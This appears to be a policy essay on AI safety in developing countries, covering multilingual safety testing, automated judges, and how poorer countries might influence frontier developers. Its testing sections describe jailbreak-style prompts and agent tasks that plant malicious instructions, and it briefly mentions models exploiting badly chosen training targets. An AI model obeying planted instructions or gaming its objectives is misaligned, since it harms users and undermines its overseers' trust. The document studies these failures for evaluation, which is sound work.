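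Wiaterek and colleagues also say that clear and stable rules attract foreign investors. That is plausible, but the New Delhi pledges are weak evidence for it. India regulates AI through existing laws and voluntary measures, and its data-centre building costs are among the lowest in the world. Its 2026 budget also gave a long tax holiday to cloud companies that use data centres in India. Investors may want predictable rules without caring whether those rules have much to do with safety.

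Their evidence on the harm from neglect is uneven. They write that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their output in 2021, or $4.12 billion. The two figures can't both be right, since Africa's output was well over $2 trillion and $4.12 billion is about 0.2% of that.

The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and never produced electricity. Wiaterek and colleagues blame neglect of local risks, though political upheaval and accusations of corruption also played a part. If engineers had settled the doubts about the site before construction, the country might have saved most of the money. But it went without the plant's electricity, so the case also shows that safety concerns can stop a technology altogether.

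There is also little evidence that safety slows development. Most developing countries have few AI safety rules that could slow anything down. Singh and colleagues report that many promising projects get stuck in "pilot purgatory", where they work in a trial but never spread, because of scattered knowledge, limited capacity and poor incentives. A government that dropped all its plans for AI safety would still have those problems.

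### Where the trade-off remains

Some work helps both safety and development. A company that wants to sell a health chatbot in Hausa needs realistic Hausa questions with correct answers to test whether the product is good enough to sell. A regulator can use the same questions to test whether it is dangerous. This is probably why the language commitment appealed to so many people in New Delhi.

But a person testing one system can't spend the same hours building another. Suppose a health ministry's only AI engineer has finished a tool that helps nurses spot tuberculosis. If the tool works, it will find 20 extra cases a month, so a three-month test would delay 60 diagnoses. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would make nurses miss 50 cases a month, and that nobody would notice it for a year. Skipping the test would then cause 60 missed cases on average (a tenth of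 600), while running it would delay 54 diagnoses on average (nine-tenths of 60). The two numbers are about equal, before counting whatever else the engineer could have built in those three months.

The answer changes if somebody checks the tool while it is in use. If a doctor reviewed a sample of cases and found the fault within a month, skipping the test would lead to only five missed cases on average, and the ministry should probably release the tool at once. A poor country can therefore reduce the trade-off by starting small and watching closely, if it can switch the tool off and trace the patients the tool missed. The same approach would be reckless for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because a single failure could be irreversible.

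India has the capacity to do more of both development and testing. Its government is supporting 500 doctoral researchers and 5,000 postgraduates in AI, according to the Press Information Bureau, and could direct some of them to testing without halting development work. Wiaterek and Perlo suggest that smaller countries pool their scientists through regional bodies such as the African AI Council. Pooling would help most with tests that several neighbours need, such as checking whether a health chatbot is safe in a language they share.

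## Whether safety tests made elsewhere hold in other languages and settings

A developing country could save a lot of money by relying on safety tests that others have already paid for. Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants nurses to use a chatbot that answers questions in Chichewa. If tests in London or San Francisco show how the chatbot will behave in a Malawian clinic, the ministry can read the results and spend its money on the clinic. Otherwise it has to gather its own evidence or accept a risk it can't measure.

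*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test's technical adequacy (its rigour and scale) from its contextual validity (how well it fits the place where people will use the system). A rigorous test can still lack contextual validity. For example, a laboratory could ask a chatbot 10,000 questions in English, repeat each five times and still learn very little about how it behaves in Chichewa.

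Two joint testing exercises from 2025, run by members of the international network, compare languages directly. Every member except the US took part in both, and Singapore's institute led the language comparisons.

### Chatbot answers in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

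The English test set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 concerned private information, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to see how the models handled innocent questions. The institutes used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 new prompts in the other nine languages, and native speakers checked them. A few languages had only part of the set.

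A third AI model, called an automated judge, then scored every answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People fluent in each language also scored the answers, and the published safety results use the human score wherever the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though the report doesn't show which model is which. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of English, so an English test would have roughly predicted them. Safeguards have often been weaker in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few tools for training and testing AI, however many people speak them. But both models also did slightly worse in Mandarin and Japanese, which are not low-resource languages, than in English. On privacy, English was the weak language, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model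 and 14 points below it for the other.

These averages hide large differences. On prompts designed to trick the models, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points on a single kind of harm, so a Kenyan agency that had tested one of them would have learned little about the other.

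Some answers were nonsense. When testers asked the model in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, it invented a film career for him, switched to English and explained where an American actress was born. That answer would harm nobody, but similar mistakes about medicine can be dangerous.

The UN scientific panel gave the example of antibiotics mistranslated as insecticides and, by Orembo's account, also reported translations that confused categories of disease. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests would not find such mistakes, because asking for a translation is not dangerous. Orembo adds that evaluations of frontier models seldom include the languages concerned, so they rarely catch these failures. The examples show that a translation error can be deadly, but not how common such errors are.

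### Agents that can act

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read files, send messages or move money. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two agents in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. One used a large closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model.

Each agent got 156 tasks per language, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was innocent, but the agent came across somebody else's malicious instruction while carrying it out. In the rest, the request was innocent but vague or risky, such as sending information to a person who shared a name with several others. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks. All the tools were simulated.

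An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a malicious instruction, completed an innocent task safely, or asked for clarification when a request was too vague. People scored the results, and two automated judges scored them separately. The table gives approximate results for seven of the nine languages. Where a team reported fraud and leaks separately, the last column averages the two.

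| Language | Larger model passed | Smaller model passed | Better judge disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57–60% | 24% | 16% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 15% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 38% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | 22% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| Telugu | 33% | 14% | 35–40% |

Even in English, the better agent failed about four tasks in ten. Some of these failures were technical, because an agent also failed if it couldn't complete an innocent task. The institutes ran each model once per language, and with 156 tasks, chance could move a pass rate by about eight points in either direction. The larger model may therefore be no worse in French or Kiswahili than in English, but its results in Korean and Telugu are probably too low to be due to chance.

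Korea's institute made a more informative comparison by matching each English result with the result for the same task in Korean. Agents passed in both languages 62 times, only in English 50 times, only in Korean nine times, and in neither language 118 times. So 50 of the 112 English passes did not carry over to Korean. If language made no difference, English-only and Korean-only passes should be about equally common. Stricter scoring in Korean could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. South Korea is a rich country with a large technology industry, so tests may fail to carry over even where a language has plenty of digital text.

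A good score in another language can be misleading too. When the user's request was innocent, the smaller model did better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team found that the agent was often bad at using its tools in Farsi, so it failed to finish harmful actions it had started. In Telugu, the larger model left 36% of fraud tasks partly done, compared with 14% in English. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A government that approved an agent because of its Farsi score might find the next version more useful but also more dangerous.

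### When an AI model marks the answers

The agent exercise produced about 2,800 records for people to read, many of them long. Laboratories use automated judges because human scoring is slow and expensive, and people who can score Telugu are harder to find than those who can score English.

In the ten-language exercise, the judge and the human scorers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. They usually disagreed because an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. For example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about having its DNA tested. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human scorer thought it still encouraged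 the test.

Disagreement was higher with agents, at 15–36% for the better judge and 23–41% for the other. Seah and colleagues found the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most kinds of task. In one case, both agents carried out a fraudulent task in English and Telugu. One judge correctly marked this as a failure in English but wrongly marked it as a pass in Telugu.

But these three languages may not be the hardest to judge. Australia's team reported disagreement of 34–65% in Mandarin, well above the main results. That may be partly because the team counted tasks that people could not score, which the main results exclude. Most languages also had few human scorers, and in the ten-language exercise some people changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

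A bad judge can distort a comparison between languages, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in Hausa, and 10% are harmful in each language. The judge works well in English. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 safe ones (2%), so it reports 113 harmful answers, or 11.3%.

In Hausa, the judge catches only 70 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. It therefore reports 160 harmful answers, or 16%, when the true rate is 10%. This makes the chatbot look much more dangerous in Hausa, although it is equally dangerous in both languages. The judge also misses 30 harmful answers, even though the rate it reports is too high.

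A lenient judge would have the opposite effect. If it caught 60 of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged nine safe ones, it would report 6.9%, and Hausa would look safer than English. This may be the more common problem, because the judges in the agent exercise were usually more lenient than people. (Both were stricter than people in Mandarin.)

Hausa speakers can estimate the true rate without reading all 1,000 answers. The judge that reported 16% flagged 160 answers and left 840 unflagged. Suppose the speakers score a random sample of 80 flagged answers and find 35 harmful, which suggests about 70 harmful answers among the 160. They then score a random sample of 280 unflagged answers and find 10 harmful, which suggests about 30 among the 840. The estimated total is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Real results would rarely be this neat, but larger samples would bring the estimate closer to the true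 rate.

If the laboratory checked only the flagged answers, it would find the 90 false alarms and lower its estimate to 7%, but it would miss the 30 harmful answers that the judge did not flag.

If the laboratory already knows how often the judge errs in Hausa, it can correct the reported rate directly:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For Hausa, this is (16% − 10%) ÷ (70% − 10%), or 10%. But somebody has to measure the judge's errors in Hausa first. With the English error rates, the formula gives (16% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%), or about 15%, so the correction would barely help.

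### Clinics, power cuts and small economies

A chatbot could be fluent in Chichewa and still be less safe in Malawi than in Britain. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that most tests assume conditions that many African users don't have. For example, only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage.

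In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. A medical chatbot judged safe because a doctor will review its advice loses that safeguard if the clinic has no doctor, or if the internet connection drops before a doctor elsewhere can intervene. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend systems that stay safe without constant human oversight.

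Risk can be divided into three parts. The hazard is the source of danger, such as a model that gives bad medical advice. The vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm, such as a shortage of doctors. Exposure is contact between the two, as when patients visit clinics that use the model. A British test can measure the hazard, but someone who knows Malawian clinics has to assess the vulnerability and exposure there.

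One analogy for using AI safety tests in new settings is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s. The organisation used much the same method everywhere, and it worked in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker. The campaign shows that a proven remedy can fail in a new setting, but it isn't evidence that AI safety tests will fail in the same way.

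Ireri and colleagues also propose changing what counts as a severe harm. They keep OpenAI's threshold for deaths and injuries, but replace its economic threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage with 5% of a country's annual output. That would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya, $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, and $180 billion for Britain. The British figure is not far below OpenAI's, so the proposal roughly adapts the developers' own standard to smaller economies.

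The proposal would still leave out most of the harms that Orembo wants to put first. To count as severe, a harm must also happen fairly suddenly, and it must not have occurred without frontier AI. Years of wrongly refused ration cards would not qualify. These conditions keep the category small enough for a few testers to handle, but a government that relied on it alone would miss a lot of ordinary harm.

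The paper is conceptual and reports no tests of its own. The joint testing exercises support its general argument on language, but they didn't test tools during power cuts or staff shortages. A better test would compare the same tool in clinics with and without reliable supervision and count how many of its mistakes reached patients.

### Which results are likely to transfer

A model's ability to find a flaw in banking software doesn't depend on where the bank is. Most knowledge about biological weapons also applies in any country, and an attacker who speaks Chichewa can write to the model in English. Malawi would therefore learn little by repeating a British test of these abilities, and more by checking whether its own banks use the vulnerable software.

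The agent exercise had a separate cybersecurity part, which did not compare languages. The British, European and Australian teams gave two open-weight models hacking tasks from two benchmarks, a harder one with 40 tasks and an easier one with 79. Most changes to the instructions, tools and other settings made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most, with the models doing far worse on the harder one. So even where language doesn't matter, a government that relies on a foreign result needs to know which test produced it.

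Ireri and colleagues also think that the causes of misalignment, in which a model doesn't do what people intended, are the same everywhere. Developers in Africa use the same training methods and kinds of model as developers elsewhere. African data differ from Western data, but both record human behaviour and overlap a great deal. A model that has learned to exploit a badly chosen target will therefore do so in Africa as well as elsewhere.

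This is a good argument against developing a separate theory of misalignment for Africa, but a weaker one against testing there. Unfamiliar languages and conditions can expose a fault that a model had all along, and finding it would be useful to everybody.

The 2025 results may also be out of date, because Mistral Large and Gemma 2 came out in 2024 and much more capable models have appeared since. In the agent exercise, Korea's institute compared larger and smaller versions of the same models, and the larger ones generally passed more often. Only automated judges scored those runs, so this result is less certain than the main ones.

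Better models don't necessarily have smaller gaps between languages. The larger model in the agent exercise did better than the smaller one in every language in the table, but its performance dropped more outside English. It scored about 20 points lower in Korean than in English, while the smaller model scored only about four points lower. The smaller model failed most tasks in every language, so its scores had less room to fall. For a health ministry, whether a chatbot is good enough in the language its nurses use matters more than the size of the gap.

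Some of the gaps may come from the tests themselves. In the Telugu tasks, translators wrote people's names in Telugu script. Agents sometimes changed the names back into English letters, and the simulated tools then failed because the names no longer matched. Canada's team translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers rather than inconsistent scoring, but a poor translation can also cause such differences.

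Translated tests can also miss local dangers. Even a well-translated test about stolen credit cards reveals little about fraud in a country where most people pay by phone. The Kenyan tasks included scams involving M-PESA, which the Hindi translators replaced with an Indian service, Airtel Money. Adapting tests this way takes more work than translating word for word and makes exact comparison harder, but a government learns more about its own country.

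A cheap filter might solve part of the problem, though it wouldn't prevent mistranslations. Canada's team tried Granite Guardian, a small safety model that checks prompts before they reach the main model. In both Telugu and Farsi, it flagged at least 96% of the prompts in each category. The team didn't report how often it flagged harmless requests, so it might also block many legitimate users.

Segun and colleagues want an early warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. That would take years, but a ministry could begin with one language and one use. Suppose Malawian nurses wrote 300 typical questions in Chichewa and checked the chatbot's answers. If they found no dangerous mistakes, the rate of such mistakes on similar questions would very probably be below 1%. Checking the answers would take 15 hours at three minutes each, and the nurses would need only ordinary user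 access. They would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

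## Whether a country without frontier developers can influence them

Suppose nurses in Malawi test a chatbot in Chichewa, find that it gives dangerous advice and send their results to its developer in California. The developer might fix the fault because it cares about patients or fears bad publicity. If it does nothing, Malawi's government will need something the developer wants or is afraid to lose in order to influence it.

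The 2024 paper on highly capable AI largely assumed that developing countries could find such leverage. Its lead author, Cecil Abungu, had argued for this a year earlier. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) make the case that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could affect whether anyone builds an AI system that causes a global catastrophe. They argue that some of these countries may host the computers that train advanced models, supply the human feedback used in training, or have programmers who can adapt open-weight models. They add that these countries' governments can shape international rules, especially when they act together.

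### Computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Abungu and colleagues expected developers to do some of this training in developing countries, where land is cheaper and governments are keen to attract investors. Distance from users matters less for training than for running a chatbot, because training involves little contact with users. In 2023 they considered a data centre with at least 10 megawatts of power large enough for such training, and they cited plans by Amazon and Microsoft to each build more than 1,000 megawatts of capacity in India over ten years.

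*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, counts 296 data centres in India, 214 in Brazil, 198 in Indonesia, 19 in Kenya and three in Rwanda. Africa has about 260, while the US has more than 4,400. These counts are a poor measure of computing power, since they put Germany and Britain ahead of China, which has 369. The 10-megawatt threshold is also out of date, because the largest AI sites now draw hundreds of megawatts. India's national AI programme has deployed more than 38,000 AI chips, but it is meant to make computing affordable for Indian companies and researchers.

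India could therefore host a large training run, particularly if Reliance and Adani build what they have promised. Abungu and colleagues suggest that host governments inspect data centres at random, require companies to report large training runs, and require owners who rent out computers to check who their customers are. A government could also demand that a run on its own supercomputers be paused if the model showed dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. Abungu and colleagues accept that American law will probably remain the main control on American companies.

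A country that hosts data centres has limited leverage over developers because they can train their models elsewhere. If a government announced strict inspections before construction began, it might lose the project to a neighbour. It would have more power once a company had spent billions on buildings and power lines that can't be moved, but the company could still put its next site elsewhere. India's long tax holiday for cloud companies suggests that its government is more worried about losing data centres than eager to set conditions for them.

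### Human feedback

In 2023 the best-known way to make a language model helpful and safe was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Data workers in developing countries do some of this rating. Abungu and colleagues cite Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, which labelled data for OpenAI and reportedly paid Kenyans about $13–16 a day. They propose higher minimum wages, more psychological support for workers and higher taxes on the contractors. These measures would make human feedback more expensive, which they hope would make highly capable AI harder to build.

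Even then, the evidence that developers depended on these workers was mixed. OpenAI recruited 40 people for an important study through two international platforms, and their nationalities are unclear. Anthropic used some workers based in the US for a similar study. Abungu and colleagues also warned that feedback from AI models might replace much of the feedback from humans, and Anthropic was already using AI feedback to make its models less harmful.

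Developers have since moved further in that direction by also training models on maths problems, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on this method for its R1 model, released in January 2025. People still write tasks and rate answers, but a developer who needs a doctor's or a programmer's judgement can't get it from the cheapest contractor.

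Higher wages would also have little effect on a developer's budget. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a new model, including $20 million on workers in Kenya. If Kenya doubled their wages, the model would cost 1% more, and the company could avoid even that by moving the work to Uganda. Human feedback is also partly a safety measure, so a company might save money by doing less safety training and still build an equally capable model. Kenya has good reasons to protect these workers, but doing so is unlikely to give it influence over frontier AI.

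Languages are a partial exception. A developer needs people who know Hausa to judge whether an answer in Hausa is dangerous, and the companies that promised in New Delhi to improve language tests will need many such people. A Nigerian university with a good set of Hausa test questions could let a developer use them only if the developer published the results. This might make models safer for Hausa speakers, though it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

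### Open-weight models

Developers have kept releasing powerful open-weight models, as Abungu and colleagues thought they might. The researchers used Meta as their main example of an open developer, but the best open-weight models in recent British tests of hacking skills were Chinese.

They worried that somebody in India or Singapore could cheaply turn such a model into a dangerous one. Low-rank adaptation makes this easier because it trains a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality when GPT-4 scored the answers, but more targeted tests showed that such models mostly copied the larger model's confident style without its knowledge. Orca, which learned from explanations of the larger model's answers as well as the answers themselves, did better.

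Abungu and colleagues want governments to require anyone who adapts one of the most capable models to assess the risks and report any problems. Anyone whose adapted model posed severe or very uncertain risks would need official approval before releasing it. Such a rule would give India power over Indian programmers but not over the company that released the original model, and a criminal in a country without the rule could still download the original.

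Open-weight models give a country some indirect influence by making it easier to refuse a closed developer's terms. An Indian bank that can run its own model can more easily demand a safety test than one with no alternative. But Cai and Guan point out that most developers of "open" models don't publish the training data, so users can adapt the models but can't fully audit them. Meta's licence also restricts commercial use of Llama by services with more than 700 million monthly users, while DeepSeek's has fewer commercial limits. And every user needs chips and engineers to run a model, so using one costs money even if downloading it is free.

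### How developing countries won at Doha

Abungu and colleagues base their claim about international rules on history, and their best example is the dispute over drug patents. In 1994 governments adopted TRIPS, an agreement on intellectual property that is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It required countries to offer patents of at least 20 years on all kinds of technology, including medicines. A patent owner can stop other companies from making a drug and so charge a high price for it. At the time, AIDS was killing huge numbers of people in southern Africa, and most patients there could not afford treatment.

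Developing countries, led by South Africa, argued that public health mattered more than patents. In June 2001 the WTO's African members and 17 other countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, made this case to the council that oversees TRIPS. That November in Doha, trade ministers agreed that countries should apply TRIPS in a way that supports public health. They confirmed that a government may, even outside an emergency, issue a compulsory licence, which allows a company to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent.

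This helped India, whose factories could make cheap copies, much more than it helped countries without drug factories. In August 2003 WTO members agreed to let those countries import copies made under a compulsory licence. The rules were cumbersome, since an importing country had to state exactly which drug it wanted and how much, and governments had to prevent traders from reselling the pills in richer markets.

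Abungu and colleagues emphasise the story that developing countries told about health and patents. That story surely helped, but these countries had other advantages. Rich countries wanted a new round of trade talks, which poorer members could hold up because the WTO makes decisions by consensus. TRIPS already allowed compulsory licences, so ministers only had to confirm an existing right. Indian companies were also offering AIDS drugs at a small fraction of Western prices, which made the threat to use a licence believable.

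Open-weight models resemble these cheap copies because they give a country another source of supply. But a compulsory licence wouldn't help with a closed model. A patent includes a published description of the invention, so a good drug factory can often copy a medicine once the law allows it. A closed model's parameters are secret, and a licence issued in Malawi wouldn't give anyone there access to parameters stored on a server in the US.

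### What India won in the climate talks

India's power in the climate talks came largely from its pollution. When governments met in Paris in 2015, it was the world's third-largest emitter of carbon, and it planned to keep burning coal to reduce poverty and supply more people with electricity. An agreement without India would have been much less useful. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that developing countries needed room to grow, and that rich countries should make the largest cuts because of their past emissions and greater ability to cut.

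The Paris Agreement reflects much of this. Developed countries "should" lead by cutting total emissions across their economies, while the text only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets. Abungu and colleagues are certain that India's forcefulness made a big difference. It probably helped, but the principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities" was already in the UN's 1992 climate convention, so India was defending something others had already accepted. American negotiators also insisted on "should" instead of "shall", to avoid a legal duty that might have needed the Senate's approval, so India won a lighter burden for itself but rich countries were not bound to a heavier one.

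Doha also gave developing countries more freedom under a rule that others had wanted. A government that asks OpenAI to test its models in Chichewa is instead seeking a new duty for a foreign company, and the history of such demands is less encouraging. Abungu and colleagues also credit developing countries with making the nuclear non-proliferation treaty fairer, but the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises still have their weapons.

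Developing countries also lack the opportunities to obstruct AI agreements that they had in trade and climate talks. They could block a trade deal in the Doha round, but the US government says it rejects global governance of AI, so it has little need for their votes. India's emissions made it essential to the Paris climate agreement, but it doesn't yet train AI models dangerous enough to worry other governments. Building such a model would probably increase India's influence, but that would be a terrible reason to build one.

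Both precedents also suggest that developing countries could use their influence to weaken safety rules. Abungu and colleagues worry that if these governments decide highly capable AI is essential to development, they might support looser international rules, relax data protection and tolerate poor conditions for data workers. The New Delhi declaration is a partial step in that direction. Abungu and colleagues suggest inviting developing countries into negotiations early and training senior officials in the risks of advanced AI.

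### Access to a large market

A government can also require companies to meet certain conditions before they sell in its country. The European Union is the usual model. Its market is so valuable that companies and governments elsewhere often adopt its rules, which is called the Brussels Effect. Okolo and Raji describe critics' concerns that these rules suit poorer countries badly because their economies, social norms and ability to enforce laws are different. But a developing country could set its own conditions for selling in its market instead of copying the EU's.

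India, Brazil and Indonesia have the most obvious potential to influence frontier developers. About 65% of Indians, 84% of Brazilians and 73% of Indonesians are online, according to the figures Cai and Guan use. That is roughly 940 million people in India, 180 million in Brazil and a little over 200 million in Indonesia, while the whole EU has about 450 million inhabitants. These people are all potential users of AI models, but far fewer pay for one. India is already Anthropic's second-largest market, but incomes are low, so an average Indian user is worth much less to a developer than an average European.

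Brazil has shown that a country can make a foreign company comply by shutting it out of its market. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had refused to remove certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. The court let X return after more than five weeks, once the company had blocked the accounts, paid its fines and appointed a representative. Meeting these demands cost X little, though, and a developer might resist an expensive safety test for longer.

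### When the threat of exclusion works

A developer that cares only about money will comply with a rule if

revenue from the market × chance of exclusion > cost of compliance

Suppose a small country is worth $5 million a year to a developer and demands a safety test that costs $8 million. Even if the country were certain to exclude the developer for refusing, the developer would lose less by leaving than by running the test.

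Now suppose ten such countries demand the same test and accept a single set of results. The developer could lose $50 million and the test costs $8 million, so the developer should comply if it thinks exclusion is more than 16% likely (8 ÷ 50). If each country insisted on its own test, the total cost would be $80 million, and the developer would rather leave all ten. The table shows how the result depends on the details.

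| Situation | Revenue at stake | Cost of testing | Chance of exclusion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | $5 million | $8 million | Cannot succeed |
| Ten countries, one shared test | $50 million | $8 million | 16% |
| Ten countries, ten separate tests | $50 million | $80 million | Cannot succeed |
| Four of the ten countries drop out, one shared test | $30 million | $8 million | 27% |
| Ten countries, one shared test, but 30% of revenue continues through private networks | $35 million | $8 million | 23% |

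Revenue also overstates what the developer would lose, because serving customers requires paying for computers and staff. If it kept only 40% of its revenue as profit, the ten countries would be worth $20 million to it, and exclusion would have to be more than 40% likely for them to succeed. But a company may also value a market for its future growth. If one test lasted three years, even a single small country would have $15 million of revenue at stake and could succeed if exclusion were more than 53% likely. Three years seems optimistic when developers release new models every few months.

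Governments can also lower the developer's cost. If the ten countries supplied the translators and test questions, and this halved the cost to $4 million, an 8% chance of exclusion would be enough to justify the expense. Supplying these may be easier than persuading more countries to join.

### Why governments may not carry it out

A threat to ban a model unless it passes a safety test works only if the developer believes the government would carry it out, and a ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Suppose people in a small country gain $12 million a year from a model, beyond what they pay for it, and the test would prevent $3 million of harm. A ban would cost them four times the harm it prevented, so the developer could reasonably expect the government to back down. But if a rival's model had passed the test and was worth $11 million a year to the same people, a ban would cost them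 only $1 million and would be worth imposing.

Competition can therefore make a threat more believable. According to *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), China, India and the Gulf states are expanding what they offer, which gives developing countries more choice of AI supplier. More choice can also lead to laxer safety standards. If a ban on an American model pushed users towards one that complies with hackers' requests as readily as Kimi K3, the country could end up less safe. A government would have to apply its test to every supplier, including any that was paying for its data centres.

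Foreign governments may retaliate too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods. His complaints included Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and its treatment of American online platforms, so the X case alone doesn't explain the tariff. But a minister in a smaller country would still notice the tariff. The US also controls exports of advanced chips, for which even India depends on foreign suppliers.

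A coalition makes the threat stronger but is hard to hold together. Cai and Guan expect more capable countries to care most about their own industries and their influence over global standards, and poorer ones to want infrastructure and finance. A developer could offer one member a cheap data centre to leave the group. Countries may also hope to benefit without taking part, because a developer that fixes a fault for nine countries will probably fix it for the tenth. Cai and Guan think developing countries are more likely to cooperate loosely on particular issues than to form a united bloc. They also recommend that regions recognise one another's testing tools, which is roughly what the shared test in the example requires.

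### Which countries hold which levers

Cai and Guan sort countries into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. The table adds the means of influence that seems most promising for each type. Some of the countries they include, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are rich.

| Type | Examples | Main resources | Most promising lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty-shaping: wants its own rules and technology | India, Brazil, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Large markets or plenty of capital, some computing power | Market access, conditions for data centres |
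| Rule-balancing: uses flexible regional guidelines | Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore | Growing digital economies, experience of regional cooperation | One test for a regional market |
| Development-first: treats AI mainly as a tool for development | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana | Young populations, many uses for AI in public services | Language data, joint demands with neighbours |
| External-embedding: relies on rules written elsewhere | Fiji, Cambodia, most Caribbean states | Few specialists, little AI industry | Votes and diplomacy |

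These types are rough, and a country can fit more than one. Nigeria, for example, might one day use access to its market as leverage, as India could, because it has more than 230 million people, but only about 41% of them are online. India and the Emirates both want control over their technology, but India relies more on its market and diplomacy, and the Emirates on money and energy.

The typology is also better at explaining power over companies than influence over debates. Cai and Guan put Costa Rica and Uruguay in the weakest group, yet Costa Rica's science minister co-chaired the safety session in Geneva, and Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77. Neither country needed a large market or a supercomputer to get other governments to listen, but this doesn't show that either could persuade a developer to spend $8 million.

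Another problem is that the countries with the most power have the least need for partners. Suppose India is worth $200 million a year to a developer. India alone could impose an $8 million test if exclusion were more than 4% likely. If it joined the ten small countries, the test might have to cover ten more languages and cost $14 million. The developer would then have $250 million at stake, and exclusion would have to be more than 5.6% likely. The small countries would gain a lot from India's membership, but India's own threat would become slightly weaker. They would probably have to offer India something in return, such as support for its proposals at the United Nations.

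## What the United Nations, regional bodies and smaller groups offer

A country that needs partners has many groups to choose from, but a small ministry can't send people to all of them. It can compare them by asking who sets the agenda, who may join, what the group can decide, and who pays.

### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024 governments agreed to create a UN scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms for both 11 months later, on 26 August 2025, and appointed the panel's members in February 2026.

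The UN chose the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a United Nations (2026) notice. The Secretary-General drew up the list, and the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years and come from all five of the UN's regional groups. They come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No country may have more than two members.

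The panel's rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve as individuals, so their governments can't tell them what to write.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment, and called it preliminary. Ressa said members had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That standard makes the report harder to dismiss, but it probably also excludes harms that few researchers have studied, which include many harms in poor countries.

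The report covers seven areas, including economics, security, human rights and the reliability of AI systems, but makes no policy recommendations. The co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments can still use the findings in negotiations. For example, a developing country that asks for help with testing can cite the panel's finding that most countries, even rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*).

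Much of the report agrees with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but Bengio leads both reports and they draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

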